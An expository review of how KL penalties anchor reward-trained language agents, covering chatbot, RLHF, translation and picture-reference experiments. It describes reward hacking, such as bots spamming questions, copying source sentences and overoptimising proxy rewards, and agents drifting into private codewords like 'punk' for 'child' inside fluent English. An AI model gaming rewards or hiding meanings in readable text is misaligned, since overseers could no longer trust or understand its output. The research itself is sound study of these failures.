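*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), reported the first substantial test of the penalty in conversation. The researchers wanted chatbots to learn from how people react, without asking for explicit feedback. Over several months, people chatted online with more than 40 models. These chats produced 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply.

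The reward combined seven signals with roughly equal weights. Five came from the person's side: positive sentiment, a change from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words typed, the length of the conversation, and laughter, which the program detected by counting "ha". The other two rewarded the bot for staying close in meaning to what the person had said and for asking questions, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

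The new bots learned only from the recorded chats and could not try out replies during training. They used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible next word, here from a vocabulary of 20,000. Many words never appear in a given context in the data, so their estimates are little more than guesses. A bot that picks the word with the highest estimate will often pick an overestimate, and training on recorded chats alone gives it no way to test that choice. The KL penalty kept the bots near realistic sentences, where some data supported the estimates. Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by 2 instead of multiplying the divergence by 2, which is equivalent to setting β = 2.

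Without the penalty, the bot exploited the reward for questions. It asked one every turn, always used the maximum of 30 words, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote recognisable English and became polite and cheerful, telling one user "i'm glad to see you".

For the evaluation, 90 Mechanical Turk workers talked to the bots for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used 45,179 pairs after filtering and 80 new raters, who talked to each bot for at least six turns. It also listed scores for the language model before any reward training.

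| Bot | 2019 total | 2019 fluency | 2020 total | 2020 fluency | 2020 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before reward training | – | – | 16.03 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 11.91 | 2.36 | 8.70 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 3.24 | 12.18 | 2.88 | 2.65 |
| Softer form of Q-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 3.73 | 11.30 | 2.73 | 2.30 |

In both experiments, the bots with the penalty had significantly higher total scores than those without it. The gain in fluency is less certain, because it was large in 2019 but almost absent in 2020, when the improvement came from quality, diversity and relatedness.

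In 2020 the untuned model scored 16.03 in quality ratings, well above every reward-trained bot in the table. The 2019 experiment had also found no gain in quality ratings over the untuned model, a result that Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote. The reward-trained bots did get more of the reactions they had trained for, such as laughter and warmer responses. In 2020 the two bots with the penalty scored 0.10 and 0.25 on a standardised measure of those reactions, against −0.04 for the untuned model.

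The largest gap was in diversity, because the reward-trained bots repeated themselves. This is surprising for a method that includes an entropy term. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots kept to a few types of conversation that had earned high rewards in a limited dataset. When they kept the penalty but trained on one reward at a time, the bot rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest total, 15.48, but still didn't beat the untuned model.

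The penalty limited the damage from a poor reward but did not improve the reward. These ratings are also weak evidence of legibility beyond fluency, because small talk has no agreed split or target picture against which to check a reader's understanding. Codewords could therefore have gone undetected.

### From chatbots to human feedback

The same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), citing Jaques and colleagues as their precedent. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best, for example the happiest. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to maximize the reward model's score minus the penalty, β × log(π/π₀).

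Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three purposes. It keeps the outputs varied, as an entropy bonus would. It also keeps them coherent and on topic, which the people judging style had not been asked to reward. Finally, it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different text may be meaningless. This third purpose is unrelated to readability, and it became one of the main reasons for using the penalty.

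Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different divergences, so Ziegler and colleagues also tried setting a target divergence and adjusting β by up to 2% at each step to reach it. Their target for happy continuations was 10 nats over 24 tokens, which makes the trained model typically about 1.5 times as likely as the original to choose each token it writes. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of comparisons. When Ziegler and colleagues let the model diverge further in a test with an automatic sentiment score, its reward went up but its samples became less natural.

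The reward function in that test was known, so the trained model could also be compared with the theoretical optimum. After two million practice continuations, a significant gap remained, but more training largely closed it. A model partway through training may therefore use a codeword much less often than the formula predicts for its β.

The penalty did not prevent an exploit that produced good English. On summarisation tasks, a model trained on 60,000 human labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of its sentences on one dataset and 98% on the other. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The original model, which served as the reference, had sometimes copied too, so it gave copying a reasonable probability.

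By 2022 the penalty was standard in training on human feedback, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) thought few people understood why it worked. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, they pointed out that an agent maximising reward alone should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences and the agent had tried every possible text. The loss of variety therefore comes from the objective itself, not just from bad rewards or poor exploration.

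Their alternative treats the reference model as a prior, a belief about what to say before seeing any rewards, and exp(R/β) as evidence that updates it. The same reward is much stronger evidence when β is small. In the earlier example, the prior odds of the codeword against the demand are 1 to 399. When β = 1, the codeword's 3 extra points multiply these odds by e³, about 20, which makes them about 1 to 20. When β = 0.25, the same 3 points multiply the prior odds by e¹², about 163,000, which makes them about 408 to 1 in favor of the codeword.

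The objective itself can be rewritten to show this. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of the proof, in which the objective becomes

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the agent, so maximising J means getting as close as possible to π*, the updated prior. Korbak and colleagues note that this can go wrong in two ways. The target may be bad, for instance because the reward favours codewords and β is too low, or training may fail to reach a good target. In the second case, a valuable but rare argument can have a high probability in π* and still never appear in practice.

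The Bayesian reading explains why a penalised model stays fluent. But, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, it gives little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why reward is observed to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

### When more reward makes the result worse

That regularity breaks down when the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this breakdown in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate the gold model's judgments of pairs of texts. They then trained language models to score well on a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

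The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R_gold = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and any divergence beyond that makes the outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

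Facebook's negotiation agents may have passed a similar peak, since reward training raised their score against the frozen partner but lowered it against people. One comparison isn't enough to establish a curve, but the direction is the same.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty hardly helped. For a given divergence, models trained with the penalty earned a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

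This result may not apply directly to dialogue agents. Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and their training algorithm already limited how far the model moved at each step. They measured preference scores, not whether the language stayed readable. Stopping early also requires someone to notice when to stop, whereas a penalty applies throughout training.

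KL divergence can be a misleading measure of how much a model has changed. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence, and a large divergence can come from changes that don't affect the reward. Methods also differ widely in how fast they increase divergence. Picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the original model, which is about 1.4 nats for the ten candidates that the Facebook agents considered in their rollouts. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit, because each update starts from the result of the last one.

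### Variety and exploration in recent work

Analyses from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern single models that solve problems with checkable answers, a setting in which some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. They are relevant to dialogue because they measure how the penalty affects the variety of a model's outputs.

In theory, the penalty prevents collapse, but it can still leave some options with almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the best penalised agent. In the example with β = 0.25, the agent makes the clear offer with a probability of about 0.007%, which satisfies the theorem but is too low to help anyone talking to the agent.

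*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that in practice models still concentrate on one kind of solution, and attributes this to the direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(π ‖ π*) tends to make a model fit one part of its target and neglect the others. But an agent that could match π* exactly would do so at the minimum of either direction, so the problem must arise because the model can't match π* or training doesn't reach the optimum.

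Reversing the divergence to KL(π₀ ‖ π) penalizes the agent for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both directions on a small model that solves mathematics problems. The usual direction worked better, probably because the reverse kept more variety than mathematics needs. The result may not hold for conversational agents, which might benefit more from variety than a model that must produce one correct answer.

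Some failures come from implementation errors. Programs estimate the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average and still push the model's parameters in the wrong direction, depending on where the program inserts it. Such errors can destabilize training or even cause it to collapse, and implementations without them produced better models. Two experiments with the same β can therefore anchor the model quite differently.

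Whether the penalty helps seems to depend mostly on the quality of the reference. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without the penalty, the model's outputs keep getting less varied during training. With it, the model keeps some of the reference's variety but gets fewer training problems right. This can improve performance on new problems if the reference is already capable, but the penalty holds the model back if the reference is weak.

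*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested the penalty at six strengths (β from 0.001 to 0.3) on a model with half a billion parameters, and compared it with a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. On the PantryPlan task, where the starting model's solutions were already varied, the model trained with the strongest penalty had a diversity score of 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 0.557 and 79.7% with rehearsal. On MathIR, the same penalty again gave more diversity (0.099 against 0.039), but the model solved only 20.7% of problems, compared with 81.6% with rehearsal.

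*SAGE* (2026) similarly describes how training with the usual penalty limits exploration. Such training makes solutions that are already likely under the reference model more likely and suppresses unlikely ones, so the trained model explores mainly within what the reference model can already do.

The supervised negotiators were a poor reference because they accepted bad deals too readily. The penalty applies to whole messages, and these models assign a firm refusal as low a probability as many grammatical mistakes. A strong penalty for diverging from them would therefore preserve this readiness along with their good English. Lowering β, the penalty's weight, would let the agent bargain harder but would equally loosen the constraint on its language.

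## The translation game: fluent English with changed meanings

A negotiator can sensibly say many different things at any point, so when an agent writes something odd, there is no single correct sentence to compare it with. Lee, Cho and Kiela avoided this problem by making their agents translate. Each message then has a known meaning, and a person has already written a good English version of it.

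Lee and colleagues found that rewarding probable English restored grammar much better than meaning. Adding a reward for messages that matched a photograph restored more of the meaning. These looser anchors also raised the task score above that of training with no anchor, whereas freezing the agent that wrote the English lowered it.

### French in, German out

The game uses a collection of 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in French, English and German. The sender turns the French caption into English. The receiver gets only the English and turns it into German. One round of training works like this:

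1. The sender reads a French caption and writes an English message, drawing one word at a time.
2. The receiver reads the message and assigns a probability to the human German caption for the same photograph.
3. The receiver's parameters move so as to make that German caption more probable, which is ordinary supervised learning.
4. The sender receives the logarithm of the probability as its reward and learns from it by REINFORCE.

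Lee and colleagues used the human English caption only after training, to measure how far the sender's messages had moved from what a person would write. Because the receiver learns too, the German reward alone doesn't keep the sender writing in English.

Both agents had first learned to translate by imitation, mostly from transcripts of talks, so they started the game able to write readable English but with little training on captions. Both were single-layer recurrent networks with 256 units, which is tiny by current standards.

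In early runs, the sender had no reason to end a message and tended to repeat the same word, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence. This cap was the only constraint on the sender they call unconstrained.

### What BLEU counts

BLEU is a standard automatic score for translations. It measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one:

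BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the human version, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four. A word that occurs once in the human version can count only once, so repeating it doesn't help. B lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the human version, and is 1 otherwise. BLEU sums the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so it is a poor measure of any one sentence.

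Suppose a person wrote "a child sitting on a rock" and the sender writes "a kid sitting on a rock". Five of the sender's six words match, as do three of the five word pairs, two of the four runs of three words and one of the three runs of four. The BLEU score for this sentence alone would be about 54. "A punk sitting on a rock" would also score 54, because BLEU doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a codeword.

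In the game, German BLEU measures success at the task, and a fall in English BLEU measures drift. English BLEU compares each message with a human caption of known meaning, but it doesn't show whether a person would understand the message. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to read the messages and act on them, so their evidence about legibility comes from BLEU, word counts and examples.

### Rewards for English and for the picture

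Lee and colleagues trained the pair in four ways: on the German reward alone, with a language-model reward added, with a grounding reward added, and with both.

With the language-model reward, the sender earns the following for a message m:

R = log p_B(German | m) + β_LM × log p_LM(m)

where p_B is the receiver's probability for the human German caption, p_LM is the language model's probability for the message, and β_LM sets the weight of the second term. One language model had learned from Wikipedia articles (the WikiText103 dataset) and another from captions in MS COCO, a large collection of photographs. The sender received this reward once per message. Giving it after every word worked less well, possibly because the sender then chased the frequent reward for English and neglected the rarer one for translation.

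The sender's training objective rewarded probable text and included a separate bonus for entropy. Together these came close to a KL penalty, which contains both terms, but their weights were independent and the reference was a general model of English instead of the supervised sender.

Grounding means connecting words to something outside language, in this case a photograph. Lee and colleagues used a retrieval network, which represents pictures and sentences as points in one space. It had learned from human captions to put each picture close to its own caption and further from others. With this network, the reward is

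R = log p_B(German | m) + β_G × log p_G(picture | m)

where p_G measures how well the message picks out the right photograph. The agents themselves never see the photographs. If the sender writes "punk" for a photograph of a child, the receiver can learn to cope, but the retrieval network learned what "punk" means from people and will match the message to the wrong pictures.

### Freezing cost more than a looser anchor

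The scores for the trained senders are averages over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Sender frozen, receiver learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and WikiText language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward and MS COCO caption model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
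| Reward, WikiText language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Reward, MS COCO caption model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Direct French-to-German translation | – | 30.73 |

The last row comes from a network of the same size that translated captions from French to German without going through English. It serves as an upper bound for the task.

Training on reward alone raised German BLEU by 8.2 points but lowered English BLEU by 14.8, more than half its score. Most of the German gain didn't require drift. With the sender frozen, the receiver gained 6.1 points by adapting to captions and to the sender's typical output. Letting the sender drift added only 2.1 more.

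In the Facebook negotiations, Lewis and colleagues froze the practice partner, so the learning agent could still change its own wording. In the translation game, the frozen agent is the only one that writes English. Freezing it rules out drift completely but also preserves every weakness of a translator trained on talks. If the translator leaves out the colour of a jacket, the receiver can only guess it.

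The sender with the caption model scored 5.3 points higher in German than the frozen sender, but 2.1 points lower in English. Adding grounding to the caption model reduced the loss in English to 0.9 points. Freezing therefore sacrificed more task performance than was needed to keep the language readable, since a sender that could improve within English did nearly as well on English and much better on the task.

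The anchored senders also beat the unanchored one, for less obvious reasons. An unanchored sender can send anything an anchored one can, so its best possible score is at least as high. The advantage must come from how the agents learn or how well they generalize to new captions.

The size of the search is probably part of the explanation. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴³ possible ten-token messages, and the sender gets only one number as feedback for each message it tries. Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchors help by narrowing the search to messages that resemble English and fit the picture. Staying close to English also lets the receiver keep using what it learned about English before the game. The agents have to learn a private code from the game's captions alone, and it may work poorly on captions they haven't seen.

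The length cap may have contributed. The unanchored sender repeated itself a lot, and each repeated word took up space that the sender could have used to describe something else in the picture.

The language models also brought in outside information, since a model of captions can teach the sender how captions usually read. This can't account for most of the gain, because the Wikipedia model, which had nothing to do with captions, raised German BLEU by 2.4 points over reward-only training, compared with 3.2 for the caption model.

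Lu and colleagues reran the game, and their results support the idea that poor search was part of the problem. They replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes the receiver's errors back through the message, so the sender gets a separate correction for each word. Without an anchor, their pair gained 11.3 points in German and lost 10.2 in English. With a frozen sender, the German gain was only 5.3, so freezing limited German even more than it had under REINFORCE. Anchored training beat unanchored training by little more than a point with their best method, much less than in the original experiment, so the large advantage there was partly due to REINFORCE's poor search.

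It is also unclear how long the anchors would have kept working, because Lee and colleagues stopped each run according to its German score. In the same game, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that regular practice on human translations protected the English for about 150,000 steps, after which it suddenly collapsed (*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*).

### "Punk" for "child"

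One of the trained senders used "punk" to mean "child". It wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose human English caption contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on the meaning during the game.

For a photograph of a child sitting on a rock, the sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The receiver translated this into German that matched the human caption word for word. It had apparently also learned to read "broken" as a rock. An English reader would have got both the person and the place wrong, even though the German translation scored as a complete success.

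The code sometimes failed. In one example, about a small child eating a snack at a table, the sender's message described a punk next to "a airline", and the receiver wrote that the child was reading a book.

Lee and colleagues don't say which kind of training produced this sender, but its broken grammar resembles that of the senders trained on reward alone. The researchers saw such changes of meaning most clearly in those senders, less with the language-model reward, and not at all when they added grounding as well. The "punk" example is therefore strong evidence of semantic drift, but only weak evidence that it happens in fluent text.

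Repetition was the most visible fault of the reward-only senders. About 9% of the tokens in human captions repeat one already used in the same sentence, compared with 35% in the reward-only sender's messages. One message described an old man looking at a table and ended with the word "table" six times. It also called the man "a old teaching", but the receiver still correctly described him as an older man.

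The language-model reward removed many of the repetitions, but it also led the sender to add quotation marks to captions that contained no speech, often several after the final full stop. The quotation mark became the second most frequent token in the sender's output, after "the". Quotation marks are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions, so the sender's output had become more like that text in a way unrelated to the picture.

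The anchored sender also used a narrower range of words. Before the game, the sender used 2,867 different tokens on the development captions. Training on reward alone increased this to 3,197, slightly more than the 3,046 in the human captions. Adding the language model reduced it to 2,438, and with grounding as well it was 2,550. The anchor improved the task score, but the narrower range of words is one sign that the sender explored less.

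### Grammar returns before meaning

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fluency and meaning are separate. For each part of speech, they counted how often each sender produced the same words as human English translations of talks outside the game.

| Word in the human translation | Reward only | With language model | With language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
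| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

Training with the language model more than doubled the recovery of "to" and of full stops, which hold a sentence together but add little meaning. Recovery of nouns and verbs barely changed, while recovery of adjectives fell by a third. Leaving out an adjective usually makes a sentence more probable, because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. In an example about an old man in a black jacket, the sender trained with the language model mentioned the jacket but not its colour.

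Grounding improved the recovery of all four kinds of content word. The grounded sender described the same photograph as "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". The phrase is slightly clumsy, but it contains everything in the human caption.

In another example, an American football player in white and red is talking to a coach. The sender with only the language model wrote "a player of white and red talking to a coach", which is almost normal English but doesn't name the sport. The receiver supplied the wrong one, "fußballspieler" (soccer player). The grounded sender included the word "football".

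During training, the senders with only the language model produced messages that were slightly more probable under a model of English than those of the grounded senders, but their English BLEU was lower. A researcher who checked only probability would have wrongly concluded that these senders were closer to human usage.

The improvement from grounding is modest. English BLEU rose by 2.0 points with the Wikipedia model and 1.2 with the caption model. Lee and colleagues found the difference in English statistically significant for every language model they tried, although the test compared only one run of each kind. In German, grounding added 1.0 point with the Wikipedia model but only 0.2 with the caption model, which is within the variation between runs.

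They also tested whether more text could replace the pictures. A language model trained on the Wikipedia articles and two sets of captions gave an English score of 23.60, lower than the score with the MS COCO captions alone. Adding grounding raised it to 24.75. They take this as a sign that extra text doesn't remove the drift. But the articles may have diluted the captions, so better-chosen text might still work.

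### What a model of text alone misses

The language model in this game is an unconditional reference. It assigns a message m a probability p(m) that doesn't depend on what the sender is trying to convey. A conditional reference assigns p(m | c), where c is what the sender knows or means, such as the French sentence, the photograph or a negotiator's goals.

Suppose two negotiators have swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball". The agent wants the ball and writes "I take the hat", and its partner hands over the ball. An unconditional model may assign the same probability to "I take the hat" and "I take the ball", so the swap doesn't affect the reward.

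A supervised negotiator receives as input what each item is worth to the agent. If only the ball has any value, the model might give "I take the ball" a probability of 20% and "I take the hat" 0.5%. The first is 40 times as likely, and log 40 is about 3.7. With a penalty strength of 1, the agent therefore loses 3.7 more points for using the swapped word than for using the correct one.

A similar argument explains why the two extra rewards worked best together. By Bayes' rule,

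log p(m | picture) = log p(picture | m) + log p(m) − log p(picture)

The last term doesn't depend on the message, so the sender can't change it. The other two terms correspond to the grounding reward and the language-model reward. With equal weights, their sum scores a message by how likely people are to write it about this picture. In the experiment this holds only approximately, because the retrieval network's score isn't a true probability and the two rewards had separate weights.

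The same formula shows why grounding alone left English BLEU at 14.20. A jumble of the right nouns can identify a photograph well, and p(picture | m) doesn't measure whether the words form a sentence.

Lazaridou and colleagues use this distinction to detect drift. They measure structural drift by a message's probability under a language model that isn't given the picture, and semantic drift by its probability under one that is. A message that is probable under the first model but improbable under the second is fluent English that doesn't match the picture.

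Lee and colleagues didn't test a copy of the sender from before the game as a conditional reference, though one was readily available. It assigns a probability to every English message given the French sentence, and would presumably have given "punk" a very low probability as a translation of "enfant". But the copy had been trained on talks and was poor at translating captions, so staying close to it would have preserved some of its mistakes. The retrieval network had been trained on captions, and could reward a better description than the original sender would have written.

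Even a conditional reference can't guarantee that a message means only what it appears to mean. Text can match human usage statistically and still carry a private meaning for those who share a convention.

A suitable condition is also harder to find for a conversation than for a caption. In the translation game, each message goes one way and gets no reply, and the French sentence determines what it should mean. A negotiator with given goals could reasonably say many things next, including offers it doesn't intend to keep, and a photograph can't depict a promise. To check the meaning of such messages, a reference would need information about what the speaker intended to do.

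## The picture game: fixed and co-trained listeners, judged by people

In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, people took the listener's place and had to read the speaker's English and act on it, which nobody had to do in the translation game. The game therefore shows how far a speaker's score with its training partner overstates what people understand. Reward training with a KL penalty produced a speaker that wrote mostly fluent English, but people understood it less well than the captioning model it started from. The speaker that people understood best used the captioning model unchanged and learned only to choose among its sentences.

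### The game and the human baselines

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 computer-made scenes with about six human captions each, many of them about two characters called Mike and Jenny. In each pair, one picture is the target and the other is the distractor. Both agents get +1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it doesn't. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

People wrote each caption to describe one picture, not to tell it apart from another, so a speaker can learn English from the captions but not how to play the game.

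Lazaridou and colleagues built 1,000 easy test pairs and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the two pictures are more alike. They first had people play both roles for 50 rounds in each condition. When the human speaker sent a random caption of the target without seeing the distractor, the human listener was right 92% of the time on easy pairs and 81% on difficult ones. When the speaker saw both pictures and chose from the captions already in the data, accuracy rose to 100% on easy pairs and 97% on difficult ones, a gain of 16 percentage points on the difficult pairs.

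### Two machine listeners

Both machine listeners are small networks that pick the picture whose representation best matches the message. The joint listener learns alongside the speaker and can adapt to whatever the speaker writes. The fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions, and its parameters then stayed frozen. For each pair of pictures, its training caption was the target's caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

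In the main experiment, each speaker trained with its own joint listener. Lazaridou and colleagues then tested each speaker on difficult pairs with the joint listener, the fixed listener and people, collecting 400 human judgments per speaker. They mixed similar speakers within a session so that people couldn't get used to one speaker's habits. With this sample size, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two speakers could be due to chance.

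### The speakers

- The reward-only speaker starts with no language and learns to send strings of ten symbols from a set of 100.
- The captioning speaker only imitates human captions. It sees the target but not the distractor, and sends either a caption built from the likeliest next word at each step or the likeliest of 20 random samples.
- Reward fine-tuning starts from the captioning model and changes its parameters by REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty of strength 0.1. This speaker still sees only the target, because a trained captioner can't easily take a second picture as input, so it learns about distractors only through the rewards.
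- Multi-task training combines the reward objective with continued imitation of captions. The imitation term has a weight of 0.1 in the weak version and 1 in the strong one.
- A reranker freezes the captioning model, draws 20 sentences from it and picks one. Reward trains only the part that picks, which sees both pictures.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried two rerankers. The "product of experts" chooses a sentence s with probability

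π(s) ∝ f(s | target, distractor) × p(s | target)^λ

where p is the captioning model's probability and f is a learned score for using the sentence with this pair of pictures. With λ = 0, the captioning model proposes the sentences but has no further influence on the choice. The "noisy channel" reranker uses

π(s) ∝ q(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target)

where q is the speaker's own estimate of the chance that a listener would pick the target after reading s.

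Suppose both pictures show Mike in a hat but only the target shows a bear. The captioning model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.20 and "Jenny is scared of the bear" 0.15. If q is 0.5 for the hat caption and 0.95 for the bear caption, the products are 0.10 and 0.14, so the speaker usually mentions the bear.

*Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) used a similar method on abstract scenes. It drew 100 sentences and chose among them by reasoning about a listener, which raised accuracy on its development pairs from 66% to 83%. That method needs a listener model from the start, whereas the noisy channel reranker learns one from the rewards.

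### What people understood

The last column subtracts human accuracy from accuracy with the joint listener, in percentage points.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | – | 50% | 48 |
| Captioning, likeliest words | 77% | 73% | 78% | −1 |
| Captioning, likeliest of 20 samples | 78% | 77% | 77% | 1 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% | 20 |
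| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | 10 |
| Multi-task, weak language term | 94% | 71% | 71% | 23 |
| Multi-task, strong language term | 90% | 69% | 69% | 21 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% | 11 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% | 13 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% | −3 |
| Random human caption | 74% | 72% | 81% | −7 |
| Human caption with least word overlap | 73% | 82% | 87% | −14 |

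The reward-only speaker was nearly perfect with its partner but useless to people, as one would expect of a code made of arbitrary symbols. More surprisingly, the speakers that began with English also became harder for people to understand. Fine-tuning the captioning model on reward lowered human accuracy from 78% to 62%, and adding the KL penalty brought it back only to 69%. People therefore did better with the original model than with either fine-tuned version. Jaques and colleagues found the same with their chatbots in 2020.

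The penalised speaker gained little from this even with its own listener, scoring 79% against the captioning model's 77%. Lazaridou and colleagues blame the difficulty of exploration, since the speaker has to choose every word from a vocabulary of 2,685. The speaker also couldn't see the distractor, which must have lowered its score. A reranker has a much easier search because it chooses from only 20 sentences.

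Multi-task training also made the search easier, perhaps because the agent kept training on captions while it learned the game. The agent scored 94% with the joint listener, but people did worse with its messages than with plain captions. Making the language term ten times stronger lowered the joint-listener score by four points and didn't improve people's results.

The noisy channel reranker did best with people, at 86%, and was the only trained speaker without access to human captions at test time that significantly beat the captioning model. The product of experts scored higher with its joint listener but lower with people. This may be because it merges the two pictures into one representation before scoring a sentence, so it can learn to use a sentence as a label for a pair of pictures. The noisy channel reranker compares the sentence with each picture separately, which is closer to what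 a person does.

Accuracy with the joint listener is therefore weak evidence of human accuracy. The fixed listener was a much better guide, and its choices significantly predicted people's, but it wasn't reliable for every speaker. Its accuracy with the KL-penalised speaker was 77%, compared with 69% for people, and its accuracy on random human captions was nine points lower than people's.

### Measuring the three kinds of drift

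Lazaridou and colleagues measure structural drift by a message's log-probability without the picture, and semantic drift by its log-probability given the picture. They add two simpler checks on meaning: the share of the message's words, ignoring words such as "the", that appear in human captions of the target, and the share of its three-word runs that appear there. In every column, a lower number means more drift.

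| Speaker | Without picture | With picture | Shared words | Shared three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, likeliest words | −8.6 | −7.7 | 73% | 30% |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | −442.0 | −279.6 | 33% | 0% |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 70% | 22% |
| Multi-task, weak language term | −18.1 | −19.7 | 78% | 18% |
| Multi-task, strong language term | −10.7 | −10.6 | 63% | 18% |
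| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.2 | −8.8 | 71% | 24% |
| Noisy channel | −10.0 | −8.6 | 76% | 30% |

The KL penalty removed most of the structural and semantic drift. The speaker's messages were practically impossible as English without the penalty, but with it they were typically about 23 times less probable than the captioning model's, which is a small difference for a whole sentence. The penalised speaker still made some errors of meaning, such as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but wrong about the picture.

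Comparing the two log-probabilities also shows why a stronger language term didn't help people. Conditioning on the picture raises the log-probability of the captioning model's sentences by 0.9. It makes almost no difference for the strong multi-task speaker, so that speaker's sentences were fairly fluent but only loosely related to the scene. The weak version chose many words that were right for the picture but could arrange them ungrammatically, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent".

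The rerankers score well on the semantic measure partly because they choose from sentences written by a model conditioned on the picture. Even so, "the tent is in the tree" came from the product of experts with λ = 0. The frozen captioning model must have proposed that sentence, since the reranker only selects sentences. Captioning models make mistakes, and if a reranker keeps picking the same mistake because its listener responds well to it, a word's meaning can change even though the captioning model stays the same.

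Lazaridou and colleagues measure pragmatic drift only through a proxy, the gap between the joint listener's accuracy and people's. By this measure, the KL penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, cutting the gap from 20 points to 10. The gap can overstate pragmatic drift because people also fail when a sentence is false. Some of the remaining 10 points may therefore be semantic drift. The gap can also understate pragmatic drift because the joint listener is worse than people at ordinary English, as the negative gaps for human captions show. A speaker could use some private meanings and still have a gap near zero.

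### True captions with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues ruled out the other two kinds of drift in a cleaner experiment, where the product-of-experts reranker chose among human captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. They then varied how much of the two agents the reward could change.

| Parts trained by reward (besides the joint listener's own learning) | Joint listener | People |
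|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

The more the agents could change, the better they understood each other and the worse people understood the speaker. The earlier "Mike has a hat" example came from this experiment. An image network that learns from reward can learn to emphasise features that a person would never connect with the caption. Partly to prevent this, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the image networks of the rerankers and joint listeners during reward training in the main experiment. This was also an anchor, but it fixed the agents' perception rather than their wording.

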